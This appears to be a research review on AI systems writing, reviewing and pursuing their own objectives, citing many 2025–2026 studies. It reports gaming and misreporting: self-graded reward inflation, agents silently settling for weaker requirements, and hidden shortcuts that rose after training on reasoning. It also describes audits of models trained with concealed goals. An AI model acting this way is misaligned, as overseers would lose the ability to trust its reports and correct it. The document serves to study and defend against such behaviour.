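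Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since two accurate models that both gave the right answer would then count as sharing an error. But shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

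### A misreading that reviews itself

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a coding agent's program and tests can share a misreading even without any pressure to score well. The paper also warns that giving the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent does not pick up the misreading, for example from the first agent's code or explanation. A separate conversation may not be enough if both agents run on the same model, because they share the same training.

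The order in which a model writes code and tests affects how easily a misreading spreads from one to the other. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when language models write tests after the code, the tests tend to repeat the code's assumptions and miss its defects. The risk is greatest when the request is ambiguous. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* found a similar problem with formal specifications. Models more often copied an incorrect program's mistake into the specification than wrote a specification that was too weak, even when the programs were simple.

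A model may also know enough to correct an error and still leave it alone. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. Told by a user that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would correct the mistake. With the same claim in its own reply, it might just stop there. Tsui measured the gap as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

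A model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would score 0.65. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 0.645. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89%, so the models could often correct themselves when prompted.

Tsui had planted those errors, so the result is weaker evidence for using a fresh reviewer than it seems. When the models saw their own real errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4% to 11% of them. A fresh copy of the same model may therefore catch a few more real errors but still miss most of them.

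A project in formal mathematics had this problem with false statements. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote some 30,000 lines of Lean on the theory of machine learning, under about 500 hours of human supervision. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept reporting that its proofs were incomplete and proposed increasingly drastic ways to restructure them, but it did not conclude that the statements were wrong. A person discovered that they were by constructing counterexamples.

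One of the three used a rectangle to put an upper limit on the area under a curve. This works if the curve is highest at the edge that sets the rectangle's height, but this curve could rise and fall. For example, *x*(1 − *x*) is 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, so a rectangle of that height has no area, while the area under the curve is 1/6. A person who draws the curve can see the mistake at once.

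People in this project normally gave the agent the exact statement to prove, so the case is better evidence about an AI system reviewing a target it was given than about one that chose its own. These were also the easier errors to discover, because the proofs failed repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck it whenever a proof keeps failing.

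### An easy objective pays its author

A system that earns a reward for meeting its own objective does better if the objective is easy. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, study a simple version of this. ("Wireheading" means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) A model gives an answer and then grades it from 0 to 1, and the grade is its reward. They make three assumptions:

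- One action, giving itself a grade of 1, always earns the maximum reward of 1.
- An honest attempt at the task earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1.
- The model can always give itself a 1.

They then prove that giving itself a 1 earns the model more than any honest attempt, whatever weight it puts on future rewards. Let γ be the weight on the next round's reward, at least 0 but less than 1. A model that always gives itself a 1 collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If it makes one honest attempt, with reward *r*, and then does as well as possible, it collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, which is more than zero. With γ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, the model collects 10 by always giving itself a 1 and at most 9.8 if it makes one honest attempt first.

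The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. A model that could do the task perfectly would lose nothing by grading honestly. The result also concerns the best possible strategy, which a model in training may never find.

To see whether models do find it, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three conditions.

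| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average external score. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, self-rewarded grades were inflated by only about 0.20. Llama largely abandoned the summaries, with an external score of about 0.05 compared with 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades, and a principal might find the inflation harder to notice because the work was mostly right.

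The comparison between 0.92 and 0.55 matters most because both groups of models graded themselves and only the source of the reward differed. The 0.55 is harder to interpret because the external score for summaries measured word overlap with a reference summary. A decent summary in different words could score low, which would make a fair self-grade look inflated. The experiment also used only two models of modest size and a very simple way to cheat. Africa and Ting say that larger models might resist cheating or cheat more subtly.

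A model can come to write easy tests or grade itself generously without planning to deceive anyone. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever brought more reward than its recent average. If the grades it gives itself vary a little at random, the generous ones bring more reward and become more common. People can cause the same effect without any training, through the models they choose to keep. A company that keeps whichever coding agent most often finishes with all its own tests passing will tend to keep one that writes easy tests.

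Unlike a grade, an objective may be read and rejected by a reviewer. Suppose a system can meet a faithful objective 60% of the time and a weaker one 90% of the time, and it gets no reward if the reviewer rejects the objective. If the reviewer always accepts the faithful objective, the weaker one still has a higher expected reward unless the reviewer rejects it more than a third of the time. The reviewer might reject a sorting specification that accepts the empty list, so the system has an incentive to write the weakest objective the reviewer will accept. Weak objectives can pass review, since the capture-the-flag players approved most of the specifications that allowed blue to lose.

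### When the objective changes during the run

Revising an objective during a run can help, as it did with SAGA, but a principal who approved the first version has not approved the later ones. In the study of requirements for old business software, about one edit in six introduced a false claim. At that rate, six unreviewed edits would have a two-in-three chance of introducing at least one, though later edits might also remove some.

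A reviewer who checks each change on its own can miss gradual drift. Suppose an agent must keep a website's response time below 200 milliseconds and raises that limit by 10% whenever the site can't meet it. Each change looks modest, but after five of them the limit is 322 milliseconds. The reviewer would notice the drift only by comparing the latest version of the objective with the first.

Revising the objective also makes scores harder to interpret. If the best score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after a revision, the results may be better or the objective may be easier. The principal can find out by scoring the old results under the new objective, but may not think to do so if the system reports only the latest score.

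Some revisions never appear in the written objective. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that think of a way to meet a requirement and then settle for something that doesn't. In one task, an agent had to add a function that repaired the damaged fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that were already fine. The agent first considered changing only the damaged fields, but then chose a method that could overwrite good ones. Its reasoning described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of the 69 tests.

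Wang and Zhang sort the reasons that agents give into four kinds:

- The requirement could mean something else.
- Some of the cases it covers will never arise.
- A weaker version is good enough.
- It conflicts with another requirement.

Any of these could be worth raising with the principal. It becomes a problem when the agent settles the question itself and carries on, because the principal still sees the original requirement and has no reason to think the agent is working to a different one.

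Asking the agent to look for its own mistakes hardly helped. In one run of 113 tasks, it raised the success rate from 43.4% to 44.2%, a difference of one task. It helped more when Wang and Zhang told the agent to act as an adviser to the people who wrote the task description, list the places where it had decided to depart from that description, and then check each of those decisions against it. This raised the success rate to 49.6%, but without the adviser role the rate was still 43.4%. They think an agent that has accepted a decision doesn't regard it as a mistake, so it doesn't mention the decision when asked for mistakes. These figures come from single runs, in which six percentage points amount to seven tasks, but the average gain over four runs was also about six points.

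### The case for one system

Having the same system write and pursue the objective has an advantage, because the objective doesn't have to include everything in the original request. The system has read that request and can still use the parts the objective leaves out, whereas a separate optimiser has only the written objective.

In *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), language models wrote replacements for Python libraries from written specifications, and the researchers ran the code against test suites that people had written separately. For 33 of 40 modules, the tests relied on names that were missing from the specifications. One module, for locking files, met its specification but passed none of 13 tests. The code and the tests were each reasonable but followed different conventions, so having separate authors caused a lot of disagreement that had nothing to do with misunderstanding the goal.

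The fear that AI systems favour their own work may also be exaggerated. Several studies have found that a model acting as a judge tends to prefer its own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suspected that the judges were often just confused. They looked at cases where the judge had got a question wrong and then had to choose between its own answer and a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and asked again. If the judge chose that wrong answer almost as often as its own, favouritism could explain little of its preference.

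On average, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remainder was larger for some models and tasks. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, about 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. All the models in the reanalysis are now old.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found a stronger effect with a newer model. Judges had to say whether programs would pass particular tests, so every verdict was objectively right or wrong. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it would pass when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. Mistakes were rare overall, which makes a large ratio easier to reach. The cause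 need not be favouritism, because a misunderstanding that led GPT-5 to write the wrong code would also make that code look right when GPT-5 judged it.

The reanalysis is less reassuring about self-review than about motive, because a judge that is confused by a question will approve wrong answers to it whoever wrote them. This fits Tsui's result that hiding the author helped models catch only a few more naturally made errors. For such errors, the reviewer's ability to recognise them seems to matter more than whether it wrote the work.

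### How far do the remedies help?

*Fixing the objective before the work starts* prevents a system from adjusting it to suit the results. Tests written at that point also can't copy misreadings from the code, because the code doesn't exist yet. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, the most important improvement was freezing the specifications before any code was written and sending questions about them to people. Adding detail to a specification also improved results more than switching to a stronger model. But freezing an objective doesn't correct a misreading already in it, and it rules out useful revisions like SAGA's.

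*Separate authorship* works best when the second author works from the original request. Blind back-translation relies on a similar separation. *LM2Alloy* (2026) proposes writing one formal specification from a system's documentation and another from its code, and treating any disagreement as a sign that the documentation and code no longer match. Using different sources probably helps more than using different companies' models, because those models often make the same mistakes.

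How the principal handles disagreement between models also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right. The vote discarded many right answers because most of the models had made the same mistake. If a person who knew the law had instead settled every disagreement, a shared error could have gone unnoticed on at most the 1.6% of questions that all 15 models got wrong. But that person might have had a great many disagreements to settle.

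*Outside measurements* address the incentive problem most directly. In Africa and Ting's experiment, an external reward removed most of the inflation on tasks with clear answers. Outside measurements also help with shared misreadings. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared tests based on an external specification with tests whose expected answers the model had made up. The specification-based tests led to better repairs, as judged by a hand-written test suite that the models never saw. Neither doubling the number of made-up tests nor combining several independent sets of them closed the gap.

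An outside measurement is useful only to the extent that it matches the intent, so someone has to validate it too. The system also must not be able to influence it. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because good grades could influence whether people trust or deploy it.

*Fresh approval of each revision* is the only one of these remedies that keeps both the revisions and the principal's control over them. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes a version for software in which people review changes to the specification and never read the code. Before a change reaches them, automatic checks confirm that at least one input and output can satisfy the specification, and that the proof fails when someone plants a bug in the program. A separate AI critic works out example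 cases from the original request and proves that the specification agrees with them. These checks would catch many vacuous specifications and some misreadings of the request. Hickey estimates that the approach would cut the attention human review requires by more than 90%, but nobody has measured this yet.

Approving every change could still be too much work during a long run. For a specification, a solver can sometimes prove that the new version accepts only results that the old one also accepted. Such a change can't let in a new kind of bad result, so it might go ahead without a person's approval, although it could make the task needlessly hard. Any change that loosens the specification would need approval. Scoring functions don't allow this shortcut, because almost any new weight moves some results up and others down. A person also can't review a reinterpretation that exists only in the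 agent's reasoning unless the agent reports it.

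## Does the written objective show what the system is pursuing?

One coding agent in Wang and Zhang's study had a requirement to preserve a record's structured fields, but decided that a method that might overwrite them was "likely acceptable". A reviewer would have been right to approve the requirement, but it did not control what the agent did.

### Objectives that run and objectives that a model reports

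SAGA's metabolic stability score is a piece of code, and the optimizer uses whatever number it returns. A molecule with a primary amine loses 0.15 whatever the planner wrote about the score. In this case the text *is* the objective, so a reader who understands the code knows how the system will rank any two molecules. (The code doesn't determine which molecules the language model proposes, so the model still has some influence.)

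An agent may write "I will fix this bug without changing anything else" and then work by its own judgement. No separate program applies that sentence to the agent's actions. The sentence is the agent's prediction of what it will do, and it may be wrong.

Eureka falls in between. Its reward code runs during training, but the finished robot controller acts without it. The code shows what training rewarded, which may not be quite what the controller learned.

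Even with an executed objective, the reader has to check the code that runs, because someone who approves a description of it may be approving something the software doesn't do. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) examined programs that had learned Connect Four with help from language models. According to the project's own summary, the training rule gave moves a negative weight after a worse-than-average result, which would make those moves less likely. But all 1,400 values that Luan and colleagues checked in one set of logs were positive, between 0.25 and 1.25, so training had reinforced moves even after bad results, only less strongly. In an earlier set of runs, the extra rewards from a language model reached the learner in only 34% to 43% of lookups, because the software had no stored reward for the other positions.

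Agents often don't follow the plans they write. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write plans for tasks such as browsing websites and repairing software, then carry them out with the plan in view. A run counted as faithful if the agent completed every checkable step in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 12% to 68% of runs were faithful. Agents followed long plans least often. For one model on web tasks, the share of faithful runs fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten steps.

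Some of that fall is arithmetic, since an agent that follows each step 85% of the time will follow all seven only 32% of the time. An agent may also have a good reason to abandon a plan, and it can skip a step while still pursuing the same goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent's declared plan does not control its later actions, but weaker evidence about its declared goals.

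Oota and colleagues also used separate code to enforce the plan's structure, which raised success on software repair from 36% to 44%. But the models were not good at choosing which kind of plan to use. Enforcement makes a text a reliable guide to what the system will do, but it also makes any mistake in the text matter more.

### Why approving the text may not be enough

A principal who approves a reported objective has compared it with their intent, but nobody has compared it with what the model will do. The argument that this matters has four premises:

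- The text can leave out something that affects the model's behaviour.
- The model can be wrong about itself.
- Training can have given the model aims that the text doesn't mention.
- The model can have learned to write whatever people approve.

If even one of these premises holds in a particular case, the principal can approve a text that expresses their intent perfectly and still get a system that pursues something else. (A system "pursues" an outcome if it consistently acts in ways that bring it about, whether or not it has anything like a human goal.) Because the premises describe only what can happen, they are a reason to check reported objectives but not a basis for estimating how often those objectives are misleading.

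There is strong evidence that a written objective can differ from what the system is pursuing. Wang and Zhang's agents reinterpreted requirements in their reasoning but left the written version unchanged. A model's reasoning can also be incomplete. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions that contained a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and rewarded the models for giving that answer. After training, 88% of responses followed the hint without mentioning it. Because the training rewarded this behaviour, the figure doesn't show how common it is in everyday use. When the researchers taught a model to admit the influence of hints before this training, the share was only 6%.

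### What models know about themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. The researchers used nine models from six laboratories, and ran three of them both with and without extra reasoning. Nine sets of tests covered behaviour such as giving in to users, cheating for reward and lying under pressure. Each set had many conditions. In the tests of giving in, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when a user objected.

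The models then predicted these rates. The score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means the predictions don't help identify which conditions are riskier. As a control, Blandfort and Pawar asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

| What the model had to go on | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
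|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

More information improved the predictions, but having a model predict itself did not. When the models could see their own past results, their predictions scored 0.19, while a different model that saw the same results scored 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves scored 0.35, better than the 0.24 for the model's own predictions. Averaging removes noise, so that last comparison somewhat overstates the other models' advantage. But each model's predictions about itself also fitted other individual models almost as well as they fitted the model itself.

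Models often behaved in ways specific to them. On the tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, most of the measurable variation was particular to the model. The larger commercial models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. Training a model on its own record improved some predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

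The models' errors were also biased in their own favour. They predicted that they would behave harmfully about 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to users 0% of the time in every subject.

This is good evidence against relying on a model's account of its general tendencies, but weaker evidence against relying on an objective written for one task. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often a behaviour occurs across many conditions. A model could get that wrong and still correctly report that it is about to repair only the damaged fields. The bias is more relevant to approval, because models understate the bad behaviour that a principal most wants to know about.

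### Looking for aims that the text doesn't mention

Researchers can train a model to have aims it will not disclose. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied how to audit models with deliberately concealed goals. The much larger test in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) draws on some of their methods.

Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. The combinations produced 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and named ten possible hidden behaviours. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

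With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a helper model to write varied text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Most of that gain came from models that had learned from documents, for which the success rate was above 80%. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Methods that examined the target's internals did worse overall than the best conversational ones.

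An audit that finds nothing is only moderately reassuring. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden aim, and an audit finds 58% of such aims with no false alarms. About 94 models pass, and about four of those have a hidden aim, so passing lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 4.5%. Real audits would also produce false alarms. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, and an investigator that always lists ten suspicions would do so even for a model with no hidden aim. But the investigator, Haiku, is a small model, and a stronger one might do much better.

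Sheshadri and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose. It is harder to say how often training creates aims that nobody intended. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 that is closer to this unintended case. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible, so cheating was often the way to succeed. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. With ordinary users it behaved no worse than the normal version and refused dangerous requests, but it would carry out some of those requests when the prompt presented them as a graded task.

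Inspecting that model's ordinary conversations would have revealed little wrong. The model misbehaved when it was working towards a visible score, as systems that optimise a written objective often do. The researchers had selected bad tasks, so the experiment shows what training on such tasks can do but doesn't establish the effects of typical training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which might eventually help to establish those effects.

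### When training acts on the wording

Some of the best evidence for the last premise comes from a small training run at Google that was not part of any production model. Google analysed this existing run to estimate what happens when developers train on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

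During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving.

Together, the two changes meant that the model left about four times as many shortcuts unmentioned. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, the number it didn't mention went from about 11 to about 46. The reasoning was still useful at the end, since nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts appeared in it, but it was less reliable than at the start. In a comparable run where training didn't take the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training on the reasoning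 caused the change, although we can't tell from two runs how large the effect would be elsewhere.

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, found that a little training against a monitor of the model's reasoning made agents more capable and better behaved, but too much made them hide their intentions while still exploiting their rewards. Developers sometimes train on a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed its reasoning to the training signal.

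The same thing could happen to written objectives. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever reviewers approve the objective it states. The model can earn the same reward by pursuing a better objective or by describing its current one better. Reviewers would see the texts improve in either case. As with a model that grades itself, this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

Principals can still review objectives, because reading one and deciding whether the work should go ahead doesn't train the model. The problem arises when approval becomes a training signal, or when a developer uses approval rates to choose which model to keep. Developers can avoid much of this problem by judging results separately and keeping reviewers' verdicts on the text out of training. Google has a similar policy for reasoning. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company as saying that it avoids training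 directly against its monitors.

### Working backwards from behaviour

If the written objective can be misleading, an alternative is to ignore it and infer the objective from what the system does. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. It is difficult because, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. Even a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour.

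The earlier delivery robot example shows why more observation may not help. The robot always takes a seven-step detour instead of the direct route, which has four steps and causes one unit of damage. Any damage weight above 3 would produce that choice, so a robot with a weight of 20 would behave the same on these streets as one with the owner's weight of 5, however long it was observed.

If the seven-step and ten-step detours both close, the only damage-free route left takes 12 steps. The owner would prefer the direct route, which has a total penalty of 4 + 5 = 9. A robot with a damage weight of 20 calculates that route's penalty as 24, so it takes the 12-step detour.

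Some of the ambiguity is harmless in any situation. A robot that doubles its weights on both steps and damage will still rank all routes in the same order. Progress bonuses are also harmless if the agent loses them when it retreats. Other differences are harmless only while conditions stay the same, like the difference between 5 and 20 before the detours closed. The owner needs every objective that fits the robot's behaviour to lead to acceptable choices in the situations it will meet, but doesn't need to identify which one the robot has.

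Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure how much ambiguity remains. They trained language models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' output. For each prompt they compared a continuation from the trained model, *o*⁺, with one from the original model, *o*⁻. They assumed that the reward for a text is a weighted sum of numerical features, *R*(*o*) = θ · φ(*o*), and that the probability of preferring *o*⁺ is

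1 / (1 + e^(−α(*R*(*o*⁺) − *R*(*o*⁻))))

With α = 1, equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward difference of 2 gives 88%. The method keeps a range of plausible weights θ instead of choosing one set, and narrows that range over five batches of comparisons.

Bou and colleagues then used the inferred reward to train the original model. After the first batch, many different weights still fitted the data, and a model trained on their average avoided toxic words by producing repetitive text that wandered off topic or broke off abruptly. Training on the rewards inferred from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real classifier did. The first inferred reward had looked like a reasonable explanation of the behaviour, and its faults became serious only when the model was trained to maximise it.

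More data can narrow the range of weights around a wrong answer, though, if the true objective depends on something the features don't capture. The test was also fairly easy, because the models were small (8 billion parameters at most), the researchers knew the true reward, and they had the original model for comparison. When they tried to recover a reward for helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity, the inferred reward picked the right response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

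Inferring a system's aims from its behaviour also depends on its actions reflecting those aims. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in simple grid worlds and found that the models often represented the relevant facts, and the value of each action, more reliably than their behaviour showed. Someone who saw such an agent take a wrong turn might infer that the turn served its objective, when the agent had only failed to act on information it represented.

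## What if the principal has no settled intent?

Every check on an objective compares it with the principal's intent, so the principal must have one. Often the principal does but hasn't stated it. But a request can have several reasonable meanings, with nobody able to say which is right. Some people work out what they want only when they see results, and a principal may be a group whose members disagree.

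A user who typed "remove duplicates" probably knew which list they wanted, so the AI could have found out by asking one question. But if the user hasn't formed an intent yet, asking can't reveal it.

### Conventions that nobody writes down

Mathematicians often know exactly what they mean but don't write all of it down. When Browning and colleagues wrote Lean versions of theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, they found that some authors rely on conventions that only specialists know. "The Fourier transform" can mean an ordinary function or a more general object called a distribution. A "solution" of a differential equation may have to satisfy the equation directly, or only in one of several weaker senses. The *Annals* papers don't always make clear which meaning applies.

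Browning and colleagues corrected published theorems that were wrong as written to match what the author presumably meant. When they couldn't tell what the author meant, they asked. This is the easiest case, because the authors knew what they meant and could answer an email.

### Erdős problem 728

Paul Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant by his problem 728. The problem is to find how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! exactly, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For example, if *n* = 10, *a* = 7 and *b* = 5, the gap is 2, and 10! × 2! is exactly 12 times 7! × 5!.

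Read literally, the problem is trivial. If *a* equals *n*, the gap equals *b* and the two products are identical, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. Erdős presumably had some restriction in mind, perhaps that *a* and *b* must both be smaller than *n* by some fixed proportion.

Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, based on an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's wording on Bloom's website was vague at the time, and the proof settled only one reading of it. People on the site's forum discussed what the problem ought to say and agreed that Barreto had a partial result. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on, and on 6 January Aristotle proved that version too. The theorem says that for any positive numbers *C*₁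 < *C*₂, infinitely many examples have a gap between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*, with *a* and *b* both well away from 0 and from *n*.

On 4 January, nobody could have said whether the first formal statement was faithful, because there was no agreed question to compare it with. The forum later chose a question worth answering, partly in response to the first proof, without discovering what Erdős had been thinking. Even the agreed version leaves some of "how large" open. Terence Tao pointed out that the same argument allows gaps as large as exp(*c*√(log *n*)) for some small constant *c*, which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log *n*.

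### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed people whose standards changed as they applied them, and called this *criteria drift*. Nine industry practitioners had to build automatic checks for a language model that picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described them. Using a tool called EvalGen, they chose criteria, marked some of the model's outputs as good or bad, and saw how well candidate checks agreed with their marks. They worked for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud.

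Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants at first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most names. One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. A check that matched those marks perfectly would have enforced a standard the participant no longer held.

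Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely settle their criteria before judging outputs. Their study had only nine participants, too few to establish that. Most also worked on a task the researchers had supplied, so they had little reason to arrive with firm views.

The closest thing to a replication, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), used people who knew their subject. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from such professionals wrote criteria for an AI system's answers, first after reading only the prompt and again after reading three answers. Some of the new criteria corrected the answers, as when a dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after one answer had recommended it. Others repeated what the answers already did. None of the experts started with criteria about visual formatting, such as a request for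 a bulleted list, but after reading the answers the dietitians added an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8.

The researchers therefore asked whether participants' standards had really changed or only adapted to the examples. Their design can't distinguish the two, because they invited everyone to revise, and everyone who revised had seen the answers.

People may also judge the same thing differently on another day without having changed their minds. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate a research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would come up again. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). One person's rating would have had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confident evidence that their opinion had changed. Yet neither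 the average rating nor the importance people gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility shifted significantly.

An AI system tuned to the first ratings seemed to select better ideas for the second round, but the gain disappeared when the researchers corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. That change averaged 0.44 points and could have been chance, so the correction is uncertain. The results are consistent with people having fairly stable priorities but applying them unevenly.

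General wishes may be stable too. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people agreed that their description of how an AI system should behave, written about 22 months earlier, still represented their preferences. They reread the description first, which made it easy to agree. And a person can keep wanting "accurate and concise" answers while changing their mind about which answers qualify.

One practical response is to start with examples instead of asking for rules first. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that derives scoring rules from examples people have scored. Somebody still has to decide which judgement counts when early and late ones differ. The later judgement is better informed, but the results have already influenced it.

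### Principals who disagree

Two of EvalGen's users had what looked like the same criterion, that the output should contain no hashtags. If a tweet said "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out entirely, and the other wanted Nike listed without the symbol. Both received the same code, which checked for the symbol, and its results matched only the second person's grades. If they had been colleagues, they could both have approved the written criterion without realising they disagreed.

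Some disagreements remain after everyone understands them. Suppose three partners are deciding what an app should put first. One ranks speed above privacy above low cost, another ranks privacy above low cost above speed, and the third ranks low cost above speed above privacy. Two of the three prefer speed to privacy, two prefer privacy to low cost, and two prefer low cost to speed. Whichever one the system puts first, two of the partners would prefer the same alternative.

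*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that no coherent measure of what a group wants can rest on its members' preferences alone, so the group must also judge collectively which values to pursue. Until the three partners agree on a way to decide what comes first, an objective can't be right or wrong about their priorities, though it can still be wrong in other ways, such as leaving out something they all want.

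### Gaps that norms fill

A single principal with firm views still can't write everything down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that this is usually impossible, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. The parties also sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

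Even a contract that looks complete may not be. Someone agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

The same happens with a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It learns a route, and later a vase appears in its way. The reward doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker would walk around the vase even if their contract didn't mention vases, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. The worker expects to be blamed, fired or billed for ignoring those terms.

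A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would not be an adequate substitute. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, breaking the vase may be the right choice, unless the vase is sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that any robust solution will require AI systems that can predict whether the surrounding community would condemn an action, and count that against taking it.

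A gap in an objective may not always be an error. "Carry the boxes across the room" is a good instruction for a human worker but a dangerous reward function for a robot. An optimiser that only runs a scoring function, as SAGA's does, can't fill the gaps in it, but an agent that interprets a written goal may be able to. A reviewer therefore has to consider both the objective and the system that will pursue it. An omission is an error if that system can't fill it, or if no norm determines how to fill it.

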